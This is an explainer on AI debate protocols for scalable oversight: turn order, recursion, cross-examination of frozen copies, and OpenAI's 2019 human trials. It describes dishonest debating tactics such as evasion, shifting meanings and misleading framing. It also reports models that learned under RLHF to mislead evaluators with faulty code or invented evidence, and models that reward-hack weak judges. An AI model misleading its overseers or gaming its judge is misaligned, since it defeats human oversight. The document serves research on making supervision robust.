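# Designs for AI debate: turn order, recursion, cross-examination, market making and the consultancy baseline

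## What an AI debate is and what its rules must settle

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for their supervisors to check. Two systems of roughly equal ability argue over a question in front of a judge, which may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge picks a winner, and the training process rewards it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and other researchers have since tried many versions of its rules.

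### Why human feedback can fail

Developers train chat models partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and training pushes the chat model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The results depend on how well people judge the answers. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, point out that people can prefer an answer for its length, its persuasiveness or its agreement with their own views. A model can then earn reward for a wrong answer that pleases the reader.

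Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how far human approval can diverge from correctness. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program, and the study compared models before and after training. On the programs, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely changed, and the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The trained model produced faulty programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests. On the passages, it learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence. The models were small and the time limits tight, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current systems. More time might not solve the problem, though. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that people can give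 poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time.

Replacing the human judge with an AI doesn't remove the difficulty. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model in training learns to exploit its judge's systematic errors, known as reward hacking, and notes that this gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model. The judge is weaker when, for example, a developer uses last year's model to supervise this year's.

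The general problem is called scalable oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) used the phrase for cases where the ideal evaluation takes too long to repeat for every training example. The designer of an office-cleaning robot, for instance, would like to reward it according to how happy a user would be after hours of inspection, but has time to check only whether any dirt is visible. The emphasis has since moved from the evaluator's time to the evaluator's ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who has run debate experiments with human judges, gives the example of an AI system that writes a long report on public policy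 or a scientific experiment for someone who doesn't know enough of the science to tell whether the report is right.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving and his co-authors began with the ways a person can supervise an AI system. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image, and can recognise a good result in others, such as a robot's backflip, without being able to demonstrate them. Supervision is harder when an answer's flaws are too subtle for the person to notice. A developer could train a system to point out flaws, but a supposed flaw may itself rest on a mistake, and so may the objection to it. In a debate, two systems continue this exchange until it reaches something the human judge can assess.

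In the original game, both debaters see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making brief statements up to a limit. The judge, who might be told to reward whoever said the most useful true thing, reads the exchange and decides who won. One model can play both sides, which keeps them evenly matched, and it improves by competing against itself, as Go programs do. To save human time, another model can learn to predict the judge's decisions and replace the judge in most debates. After training, the model can answer a user's question without a debate.

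The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. In the 2026 training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge model votes eight times on each exchange. If six votes go to one debater, Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and her opponent, Bob, receives 0.25. These rewards add up to one instead of zero, but this doesn't change how either should play. Opposed interests matter because nobody can specify in advance what honesty consists of. If the rules rewarded both debaters for appearing honest, they could collude by telling consistent lies.

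Debate rests on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical matter, true in some settings and perhaps false in others. Its consequence for training comes from the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose the rules are even, so that two honest debaters each win half the time, and honest debating beats every lying strategy more than half the time. Then lying can't be part of an equilibrium. A liar's opponent can win more than half the time by being honest, so the opponent's best strategy leaves the liar winning less than half. The liar could win at least half the time by switching to honesty.

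So "optimal play is honest" describes the strategies that ideal training would settle on. It doesn't guarantee that any particular debater is honest, or that the judge gets any particular question right. Some theoretical work uses a stronger standard than a Nash equilibrium. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for example, aims for a dominant strategy, which is best whatever the opponent does.

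Real debaters only approximate optimal play. The human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) were strong, but they could still make mistakes such as misreading the story they were arguing about. Irving and his co-authors raised two other worries. The first is that training could cycle, with both debaters becoming honest and losing the habit of catching lies, until one starts lying again and wins for a while. The second is that the judge may be the weak point. If Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, it isn't obvious that any reply from Bob will change the judge's mind.

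Beth Barnes, who ran trial debates between people at OpenAI, said in an interview with Daniel Filan that a single transcript proves little. One side's win is evidence for its answer only if the other side played well enough to raise the relevant criticisms, and training gives that side a reason to do so.

### One debate from question to verdict

The 2018 paper's example begins with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge, picturing the weather, leans towards Bali. Alice replies that the judge can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. The judge hadn't thought of the passport and now leans towards Alaska. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice doesn't expect anything else she could say to change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bob wins.

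The judge would have been wrong to stop early. After the opening answers, Bali looked obviously right, but for a poor reason. After Alice's objection, Alaska looked right because the judge didn't know about the faster service. The exchange ends when a debater gives up, not when the judge feels certain.

Suppose Bob had invented the two-week service. Alice would only have to say so and point to the passport office's published waiting times. Bob would need another falsehood to explain the published times, and Alice could attack that one too. She doesn't have to answer everything Bob says, because under the 2018 rules a flaw in one of his arguments is enough for her to win. In a school debating competition, by contrast, judges penalise a speaker who leaves an opposing argument unanswered.

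The debaters also leave out a lot, including Bali's beaches and Alaska's pleasant summers. A full case for either destination would be a large tree of points, replies and replies to replies, and the debate follows a single path down it. Bob chooses where to attack, so if he can't find a bad branch in Alice's case, that is some evidence that the branches nobody discussed are sound. The rules forbid changing the subject for the same reason. If Alice answered the case for Bali with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", she should lose, because she would have abandoned Alaska.

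Irving and his co-authors compare debate to Go. A novice can't tell whether a professional's opening move is good, but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score. The comparison helps only up to a point, because a debate's judge, unlike Go's scoring rule, might err.

### What the rules must settle

The word "debate" also names a different family of methods, in which several models discuss a question and then vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) describe the usual form in *Debate or Vote*. Each model answers independently, then revises its answer over a few rounds after reading the others' answers from the previous round, and the most common final answer is chosen. The models are peers trying to produce a better answer as a group, with no judge and no reward for winning. Choi and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from the vote and little from the discussion.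 This result does not show whether arguments help a weaker judge check a stronger system.

For debate before a judge, the full set of rules is called a protocol. It says what the debaters may do and how the judge should assess them. Apart from the number of rounds and the length of each statement, a designer has these choices to make:

- Turn order. With sequential turns, each debater sees everything said so far before speaking. With simultaneous turns, both write their contribution to a round without seeing the other's contribution to that round.
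- Free text or recursion. In free text the debaters decide which points to pursue. Recursion means choosing one disputed subclaim and making it the whole subject of the next round, until the dispute is small enough to judge.
- Who may question whom. Judge questioning lets the judge put questions to the debaters. In cross-examination, a debater questions a frozen copy of its opponent, saved when a statement was made, which knows nothing of what followed. The copy can't adjust its story to fit later events, and no human debate can use this rule, because nobody can save a copy of a person.
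- Assigned or chosen positions. A designer may assign each debater an answer, which forces one of them to defend a falsehood if only one answer is right. The 2018 proposal left both free to choose. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, defined a form in between, open debate, where one debater argues for the answer it prefers and the other must oppose it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let a proposer write an answer and a critic decide whether to agree.
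- A verdict or a probability. The judge may simply name a winner, or say how likely each answer is to be right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked for a choice together with a confidence from 0 to 100. A graded score can also set the reward, so that a debater who is behind has less to gain from a wild gamble.
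- What to compare the result with. In direct answering, the judge answers alone, with no help from a stronger system. Another common comparison is consultancy, in which a single advisor argues to the judge.

These choices interact. For instance, a critic who may agree with the proposer can't also have an assigned position. Experiments that differ in several choices at once are hard to compare, even when they are all called tests of "debate".

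### What the judge can see

Most experiments report judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge's verdict matches the known right answer. Guessing between two answers, one of them right, gives 50%. Debate is meant for questions that nobody can check, but experimenters can only score questions whose answers somebody already knows. They usually deal with this by picking a judge who knows less than the available experts and testing whether debate brings the judge closer to the experts' answers.

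A debate can put the judge at a disadvantage in two ways. In a hidden-text task, the debaters can read a source text that the judge cannot. The text is often a short story of several thousand words, and the debaters can show the judge passages that software has checked against the original. In a full-view task, the judge sees everything the debaters see but is less able. For example, the judge might be a small model looking at the same mathematics problem or computer program as two larger models.

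Debates about text hidden from the judge build on an idea in the 2018 paper. No systems that could out-argue a person were available, so the paper proposed giving the debaters more information than the judge as a substitute for better reasoning. In one of its games, the debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge doesn't. The debaters may talk freely, and each may reveal a single pixel. Alice, who is honest, marks a thin rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to claim the photograph shows a dog, says that the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They narrow the dispute to one pixel, which Alice reveals. The game depends on that pixel being genuine, because debaters can't usefully argue about something hidden if neither can ever show any of it. When the hidden material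 is a story, checked quotations serve the same purpose.

When the text is hidden from the judge, debaters can raise the judge's accuracy by supplying missing evidence, even if the judge is no better at telling a good argument from a bad one. In a full-view task, the judge already has the material, so any improvement has to come from the debaters' help in understanding it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that most findings in debate's favour come from settings that deny the judge the reference material, and describes this as an artificial barrier. Future supervisors will probably lack some facts, but Kenton and colleagues argued in 2024 that the gap between people and far more capable systems is likely to extend to mathematical and logical reasoning too, and quotations alone won't close that gap.

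## Arguing in turn or at the same time

Debaters who speak in turn can answer their opponent's latest statement, while those who speak at the same time can answer only statements from earlier rounds. But speaking in turn may favour one side, because one side has to speak first and one has to speak last.

### One debate run both ways

In a two-round version of the vacation debate, Alice argues for Alaska and Bob for Bali. If they speak in turn, the debate might begin as before, with Alice's passport objection and Bob's reply about the expedited service. Alice then says that the expedited service requires proof of travel, which the judge doesn't have. Bob answers that the judge can book a flight today and use the booking as proof. The debate ends there, so Alice has no chance to say so if the flights are sold out.

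If they write at the same time, Alice still opens with the passport, but Bob doesn't know she will, so he writes that Alaska is dark and freezing in February. In the second round, Bob brings up the expedited passport, while Alice says that the judge owns warm clothes and wants to see the northern lights. The judge gets two short exchanges instead of a longer one, and the proof of travel never comes up.

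| Statement | Already read, if they speak in turn | Already read, if they write at the same time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice, round 1 | Only the question and the two answers | Only the question and the two answers |
| Bob, round 1 | Alice's first statement | Only the question and the two answers |
| Alice, round 2 | Both first statements | Both first statements |
| Bob, round 2 | Both first statements and Alice's second | Both first statements |

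Taking turns, rather than writing at the same time, changes only Bob's position. Each time he writes, he has read one more statement than he otherwise would have, and he has the last word. Over *n* rounds, taking turns allows a chain of 2*n* statements, each answering the one before. Writing at the same time allows a chain of only *n*, so the debaters need twice as many rounds to pursue a single point equally far.

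### The case for each order

When debaters take turns, each claim can get a direct reply, so the debate can narrow to one small disagreement. The proofs about debate in the 2018 paper depend on this order. Suppose Alice states the total of a long column of figures and gives a subtotal for each half. If the total is wrong, either the subtotals don't add up to it, which the judge can check, or at least one subtotal is wrong, and Bob says which. He can only do that after reading them. Alice then has to split the disputed half, and so on until the judge is checking a single figure. In logical terms, Alice should win if she has a statement that survives every possible reply, which assumes that Bob chooses his reply after seeing her statement.

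Sequential play may also be easier to learn. In a game where players move in turn and can see everything, there is always a best move. When players move at the same time, there may be no best move, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the best a player can do is choose at random. Irving and colleagues warned that this might make simultaneous debate noisier or harder to learn.

Simultaneous turns are meant to make debates fairer. When one model plays both sides, the debaters are equally able, but the speaking order can still favor one of them. Irving and colleagues thought this advantage might be large, and noted that experimenters could measure it. Besides simultaneous turns, they suggested running each debate twice with the order reversed and asking the judge who did better overall, which doubles the reading. They also suggested borrowing *komi* from Go, the 6.5 points given to the second player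 to make up for moving second. This would require judges who can give graded scores, and the paper leaves open how to ask for them.

Choosing at random who speaks first makes the contest even on average, which may be enough for training. It doesn't help a user who relies on a single verdict, because one debater still had the better place in the speaking order in that debate.

The advantage of speaking last depends on when the debate stops. If it runs until one side has nothing left to say, the last speaker gains little. If the number of rounds is fixed, the last speaker can make a claim that the opponent could have refuted with another turn. Irving and colleagues proposed checking a debate by asking for the judge's opinion after successive statements. If each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end, the debate isn't working.

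### The 2018 digit experiment

The 2018 paper's one completed experiment shows how much moving second can help a debater. The debaters, but not the judge, saw an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels, up to a total of four or six, and the judge saw only those pixels. A debater couldn't lie about a pixel but could choose a misleading one.

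Irving and colleagues first trained the judge, a small neural network, to recognise digits from a few nonzero pixels chosen at random. It identified the right digit 48.2% of the time with four pixels and 59.4% with six. They did not train the debaters. To approximate the best possible play, a search program chose each move by playing out 10,000 continuations and scoring them with the judge.

The game had two versions. In one, the liar had to commit to a false digit before the first pixel was revealed, and the judge picked whichever of the two claimed digits better fitted the pixels. In the other, the liar did not commit to a digit and won if the judge's favourite among all ten digits was wrong. The table gives the share of images on which the honest debater won.

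| Pixels | Who moved first | No commitment | Label fixed in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate with a fixed label raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2% with four pixels, and from 59.4% to 88.9% with six. The experimenters played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them worked. This offsets the advantage the judge might seem to get from choosing between two digits instead of ten. They averaged three games per lie so that a lucky search wouldn't give the liar a win. The averaging made little difference, since accuracy without it was 83.8% with four pixels and 87.7% with six.

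The honest debater did better moving second in every condition. When the liar did not have to commit to a label in advance, moving second raised the honest debater's win rate by 17.4 percentage points with four pixels and 14.1 points with six. When the liar did have to commit, the gains shrank to 2.9 and 3.0 points. Precommitment therefore made lying much harder and removed most of the effect of turn order.

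Making the liar commit to a digit helps the honest debater. An uncommitted liar can see which pixels the honest debater has revealed and switch to any wrong digit that still fits them, so the honest debater has to guard against nine lies at once. Once the liar has said "8", the honest debater can concentrate on pixels that fit the true digit but not an 8. Irving and colleagues explain the advantage of moving second by strategy stealing, a term from game theory. The second player can ignore the opponent's latest pixel and play as if moving first, so any winning strategy for the first player is also available to the second.

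Most successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. The paper suggests that this may have been due to its rule that debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels. An honest debater could have disproved an 8 by showing an empty spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rule didn't allow it.

The experiment measures what a debater gains from seeing the opponent's move before making its own. It leaves out much of what could make order matter in a written debate. The judge saw all the pixels together at the end, so nobody could shape its first impression, and every piece of evidence was genuine. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Kovařík followed up the experiment in 2019 by using debate to train an image classifier.

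### Setting the framework first

Speaking first can be an advantage when people debate in words, too. In OpenAI's 2019 trial debates, the debaters at first took turns writing short free-text statements. A dishonest debater who went first could break the problem down wrongly and then fill in the pieces with true claims. The honest debater then had to attack this account of the problem, which seemed to go worse than when the honest debater built the case.

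One question from the trials shows how this might work. When a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts, does the water level fall, rise or stay the same? It stays the same. A dishonest debater could suggest that it falls by saying that part of the bubble lies below the waterline and takes up room there, that the air escapes as the ice melts, and that ice shrinks when it turns to water. All of that can be true, but it leaves out the ice above the waterline, which also melts and makes up the difference. The honest debater has no false statement to point to, so they have to persuade the judge that the argument was incomplete after the judge has already started thinking in those terms.

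The OpenAI researchers moved to a more symmetrical format in which both sides answered at the same time, built a case and objected to the other's. The judge therefore sees the honest framework alongside the misleading one. The researchers based the change on their impression from watching debates, which is much weaker evidence than the digit results. They listed first- and last-speaker advantages as a separate worry, so the problem may be more about who gets to build the case than who speaks first.

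### Turn order in debates between language models

Later experiments have often used simultaneous turns. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran three simultaneous rounds on questions about stories hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2024) did the same across nine tasks, most of which hid nothing from the judge. Elasky and colleagues mixed the two orders. The critic has to read the proposer's answer before deciding whether to agree, so that step is sequential, but both then write their speeches at the same time.

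| Experiment | Turn order |
| --- | --- |
| Irving and colleagues, digit game | Sequential, with results for each side moving first |
| OpenAI's trials between people, 2019 | Sequential at first, later simultaneous |
| Khan and colleagues | Simultaneous, three rounds |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Simultaneous, three rounds; sequential in a side comparison |
| Elasky and colleagues | Critic reads the answer first, then two simultaneous rounds |

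Few experiments have directly compared arguing in turn with arguing at the same time. Kenton and colleagues did so in a side comparison, with Gemini Pro 1.5 models as debaters. They expected that taking turns might favor the second speaker, who can rebut the first speaker's final argument without being rebutted in return. Judge accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two formats, and they concluded that the asymmetry was unimportant.

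That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. Kenton and colleagues balanced which debater had the right answer, so if speaking last helps, it helps the honest debater in half the debates and the dishonest one in the other half, and the two effects largely cancel in the average. An average can hide a large difference. In the digit experiment, the 59.7% for four pixels without commitment is the average of 51.0% and 68.4%. Finding a last-speaker advantage would require comparing accuracy when the honest debater speaks last with accuracy when it speaks first.

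Replies also seem to have made little difference in these debates, which is another reason for caution. Kenton and colleagues also cut the debates from three rounds to one, which removes every reply when turns are simultaneous, and found no significant effect. Elasky and colleagues dropped the rebuttals from their debates and saw no measurable change. If the judge does as well without replies, who replies last can hardly matter. Kenton and colleagues say this could change once training teaches debaters to use the later rounds to attack what their opponents said earlier.

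The format of the debates may also have kept the effect small. Kenton and colleagues assigned each debater an answer, so nobody could settle on a lie late in the debate, as the uncommitted liar did in the digit experiments. In those experiments, turn order mattered least when the liar had to commit to an answer in advance.

Replies may matter more to human judges. Khan and colleagues read the debates that their human judges got wrong. In 26% of them, one cause was that the debater with the right answer hadn't responded adequately to its opponent, while poor choice of quotations was a cause in 67%. None of the 16 judges who answered a questionnaire said they usually made up their minds after the first round. Kenton and colleagues used only model judges in their comparison, so it doesn't show whether turn order matters to people.

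Even when two debaters write at the same time, the judge has to read one of them first. Khan and colleagues found that model judges could change their verdict when the same arguments appeared with the answers swapped. GPT-3.5-Turbo did this most, while human judges showed little of this bias. They therefore had the model judge read every debate twice, once in each order. The bias is separate from any advantage that comes from the order in which debaters write, but it can distort the same accuracy figures. If the right answer always comes first, a judge that favours the first answer will look more accurate than it is. Kenton and colleagues also found the bias, and it was stronger in debates than in their other protocols. Running each question in both orders didn't significantly change their average accuracy, so they recommend just randomising which answer comes first.

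## Trial debates between people: how recursion and cross-examination were designed

The OpenAI trials that led to simultaneous turns also produced detailed rules for recursion and cross-examination. Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving ran the trials in the second half of 2019, with people standing in for the AI systems. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* had called for more research on the human side of AI alignment, and the trials were a response to it.

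Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), explain the idea with a layperson who hires a physicist to answer questions. If the layperson pays according to how good the answers look, the physicist can get away with lazy or wrong ones. An AI system that knew more physics than its evaluators could do the same if it were rewarded for their approval. Rules that get honest answers out of human experts might therefore work for AI systems too. If no rules work for human experts, the AI problem is probably hard as well.

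### How the trials worked

In each debate, two people who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who didn't. One had to defend the right answer honestly, while the other defended a clearly worse answer with any argument that might work. The judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide, and the team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

The questions, including the one about the melting ice cube with an air bubble, came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need careful thought but little calculation. The team wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong, with one clearly right answer and no single argument that settled it. Some promising questions didn't meet these criteria. For example, videos show how a falling slinky behaves, but nobody could find a good explanation of why, so an honest debater would have had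 evidence but no argument. Other questions proved underspecified when somebody tried to build the dishonest case and found it reasonable.

The team first planned a more conventional experiment, in which debaters would take turns writing statements of up to 350 characters and many workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, would judge the transcripts. The workers tended to rush. The team then brought in better judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still didn't work reliably, so careless judging couldn't be the whole explanation. The team stopped collecting statistics and worked on the rules, mostly playing the debates among themselves.

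The researchers ran debates until the dishonest side found a trick that worked, described the trick as precisely as they could, wrote a rule against it and started again. If a set of rules held up, they planned to test it further with harder questions, more debates and rewards for anyone who found a dishonest way to win under it.

This is a good way to find rules that fail, because it doesn't take many debates to see when a dishonest strategy reliably beats a capable honest debater. It is much less useful for finding out how often debate works. The same small group wrote the rules, chose the questions and played many of the debates, and they didn't report how often judges were right under each version. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for what they had done.

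She also said that people's failure to break a set of rules wouldn't be enough reason to trust those rules with a powerful AI system. She hoped for principled arguments that a rule excludes a whole class of dishonest strategies. So a rule from these trials is only as convincing as the argument for it, and the trials mainly show why somebody thought the rule was needed.

### Evasion, and recursion on one objection

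In the free-text debates, the honest debater would point to a flaw and the dishonest debater would avoid discussing it. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant, then asked a new question. Barnes and colleagues say this debater was pretending not to understand in order to stall and take control of the discussion. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections had been answered. In many debates, both sides ended up repeating their best arguments in slightly different words.

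Barnes doubts that more careful reading would solve this. If two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, a listener who knows no physics can't tell which supposed mistake to look into. The debaters often can, so the rules should use their knowledge.

The team's answer was recursion. Under the rules of February 2020, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. A round then goes as follows:

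1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, made up of two to four supporting claims. The argument and the statement it supports can have at most 250 characters in total.
2. Each reads the other's argument and writes objections to it, again at the same time and within 250 characters. An objection may attack one claim or the way the claims fit together.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
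4. One challenged objection, with the claim it attacks, becomes the whole subject of the next round.
5. The debate ends when no challenged objections remain or when it reaches a fixed depth. The judge decides the final round, and its winner wins the whole debate.

A debater who challenges an objection therefore stakes the debate on it. The next round is only about that objection, so they can't escape by changing the subject. The judge may read earlier rounds to understand the final one, but should decide the debate only on who won the final round. To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to pursue.

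Judges were also told to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. The judge can then treat any claim both debaters accept as true, and a debater caught lying should lose. This saves the judge from weighing two long cases against each other. Both debaters might lie during training, but Barnes and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect optimal play, which depends only on how an honest strategy performs against each dishonest one.

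It could still affect learning, because if judges reliably reward only complete honesty, a model that lies slightly less than before may get no credit for the improvement. A reader of the post suggested that the less dishonest of two liars would still have an advantage, because the other would usually be the first to tell a lie that its opponent could expose. The reader expected the exposed liar to reply that the point was irrelevant, so the advantage would depend on how strict judges were about small falsehoods.

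The team was less satisfied with its instructions about conceded objections. If a debate ended early, judges were to assume that the conceded objections were probably valid and that nobody had a good objection to anything else. But a debater may concede for tactical reasons. Suppose the dishonest debater has a 10% chance of winning and so gains by raising any objection with a better chance than that, even a false one. The honest debater, who is winning comfortably, may prefer to concede it and keep their lead rather than risk the debate on a challenge. The judge would then take a false objection to be valid. How much a judge should infer from a concession depends on when debaters concede, which depends on what they expect the judge to infer.

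### Ambiguity, and questions to a frozen copy

Recursion stopped debaters from changing the subject, but they could still change what their words meant. Each round covered one short claim without much of the context that gave it meaning, and 250 characters were too few to define an unfamiliar concept.

Suppose a dishonest debater argues for Y by saying that X is true and that X implies Y, where X has two meanings. The weaker one is true but doesn't imply Y, and the stronger one implies Y but is false. If the opponent attacks the claim that X is true, the debater defends the weaker meaning. If the opponent attacks the step from X to Y, the debater switches to the stronger one. Philosophers call a similar trick the motte-and-bailey fallacy.

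The judge can't rule against a debater just for being vague, because the honest debater has the same 250-character limit and will be vague too. If a word has only two meanings, the honest debater can ask which one the opponent intended, but if a concept has many, sorting them out may take more text than the judge can read.

In the ice debates, a dishonest debater argued that as the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, displaces more water and makes the water spill over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together, or only the ice. The remaining ice does sink and displace more water, but the total displaced by the ice and air together doesn't increase, so the water doesn't spill over. The debater switched between the two meanings depending on which part of the argument was under attack. Honest debaters couldn't reliably explain the switch to the judge.

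Barnes first considered making debaters write down every claim they might need before the debate began. But a debate can go in too many directions for a list to cover, especially when an opponent is looking for a question it leaves out. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Barnes told Filan that Voss suggested asking the question to a version of the debater that lacked the knowledge gained later.

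That suggestion became cross-examination. Each time a debater writes an argument, an objection or an answer, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later send the copy a question of up to 200 characters, and the copy answers within the same limit. The opponent may ask the same question several times, perhaps ten, and choose one answer to show the judge in place of an argument. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up the judge's time only if a debater uses the result.

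#### The prime-number debate

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rule with a question about prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19). The debater gets the extra one by claiming that there are five primes up to 10. The honest debater objects that there are only four, and the debate recurses on that objection.

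Now the dishonest debater has to argue that there are five primes up to 10. They can split the range in two and say that there are three primes up to 5, which is true, and two "between 5 and 10". This adds up to five only because it counts the number 5 twice. The mistake is in the addition if "between" includes 5, and in the second count if it doesn't.

| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Are there two primes in that range? | Can the two counts be added? | What the honest debater should attack |
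| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Includes 5 | Yes, 5 and 7 | No, 5 appears in both halves | The addition |
| Leaves out 5 | No, only 7 | Yes | The second count |

Without cross-examination, the dishonest debater can wait to see which step the honest debater attacks before committing to a meaning of "between". They can then say that it includes 5 if the attack is on the second count, or that it excludes 5 if the attack is on the addition.

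Before objecting, the honest debater uses cross-examination to ask a copy of the opponent to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs for less than, greater than and equal to. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. Under that definition, the addition is sound but the second count is false. The honest debater objects that the range contains only one prime, and the debate recurses once more, so the judge has to check only the numbers from 6 to 10 instead of all the numbers up to 20. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have objected to the addition.

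#### Why the copy must not know what followed

A dishonest debater chooses a meaning to suit the attack, so the copy must answer without knowing which branch of the argument the opponent will pursue. If the copy sticks to one meaning, the honest debater attacks whatever that meaning makes false. If it varies its answers, the honest debater repeats the question until two answers conflict, then shows both to the judge. A copy that chose between two meanings by tossing a coin would have about a one in 500 chance of giving the same answer ten times in a row.

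A copy might also refuse to choose between two readings of a claim. In the ice debate, the honest debater could ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If it doesn't, the other debater hasn't shown that the total displacement increases. If it does, the first claim fails, because the air escapes instead of sinking lower. If the copy rejects both readings, the honest debater can rephrase the question to address its objection, then show the judge that it still won't answer. A debater who refused to say whether a claim was true would also find it harder to rely on that claim later. Barnes and colleagues still thought someone might find a way around cross-examination, probably by combining evasion and inconsistency.

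The argument for the rule is strong for simple cases like the primes. For harder concepts, which might take many questions to define, Barnes and colleagues offer what they call a hand-wavy argument and a few promising examples from their physics debates. In theory, cross-examination also enlarges the class of problems that debate can settle.

That theoretical argument assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows, including how the other's copies would answer. One reader objected that two copies of a model might think about different things. For example, if they raced to solve different puzzles, neither would know the other's solution. Someone replied in the comments that the debaters could share their activations (the intermediate results of a model's calculations) as well as their trained weights, which would in effect make them one model consulted twice, but added that they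 were fairly uncertain about such details.

Sharing this much also creates a problem. A dishonest debater needs its copies to give consistent answers that its opponent can't predict, but the opponent is another copy. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are identical, teammates must make the same move or lose, and no team can communicate in secret. Any method teammates use to agree on a move also reveals it to the other team. The researchers suspected that such a game has no equilibrium, so training might produce strange or unstable behaviour.

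### How people imitated the copies

Since nobody can copy a person, the team needed rules that would give human debaters the same incentives. Under one of these rules, backtracking, the debaters tell each other as much as they can about what they mean. If Alice asks Bob a cross-examination question and his answer surprises her, they return to the round in which he made the statement. Bob commits to the answer, and they replay the debate from there, with Alice free to attack somewhere else. Once a debate ends without backtracking, Alice has foreseen every answer she needed, so she has the same protection as if Bob had committed to his answers at the beginning.

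Backtracking depends on good faith, because a losing debater could keep sending the debate back. The team accepted this in trials because they wanted to find out what would happen under a rule that AI systems could follow properly, so the human version didn't have to withstand cheating.

The other method used teams of two and relied less on good faith. Alice and Bob each have a partner, who leaves the room while they debate. Alice and Bob also write notes explaining what they mean, but the judge doesn't see them. If Alice thinks Bob has adjusted an answer to suit later events, she can challenge it. Bob's partner reads the debate and the notes only as far as the original statement, and answers the same question. Alice's partner then reads the whole debate and tries to identify which answer came from Bob's partner. If Alice's partner guesses correctly, Alice's team wins.

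Barnes and colleagues hadn't tried the team version when they published it, and readers soon found problems. Alice's partner has an even chance of guessing right, so a team that expects to lose should challenge an answer even if there's nothing wrong with it. The partner also reads the whole debate, so a debater could use a challenge to pass information to a teammate. If the rules allowed only one challenge per debate, a dishonest team might use it early so that the honest team couldn't. Bob's partner might also predict how the debate would go and give an answer to match Bob's.

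The post hadn't said what would happen after a wrong guess, but one reader pointed out that even losing the debate wouldn't deter a team whose chances were already below 50%. Another reader agreed that this was a fatal flaw and said that a baseless challenge should have almost no chance of succeeding. They proposed replacing the guess with a yes-or-no question that Bob and his partner would both answer. Alice would win if their answers differed.

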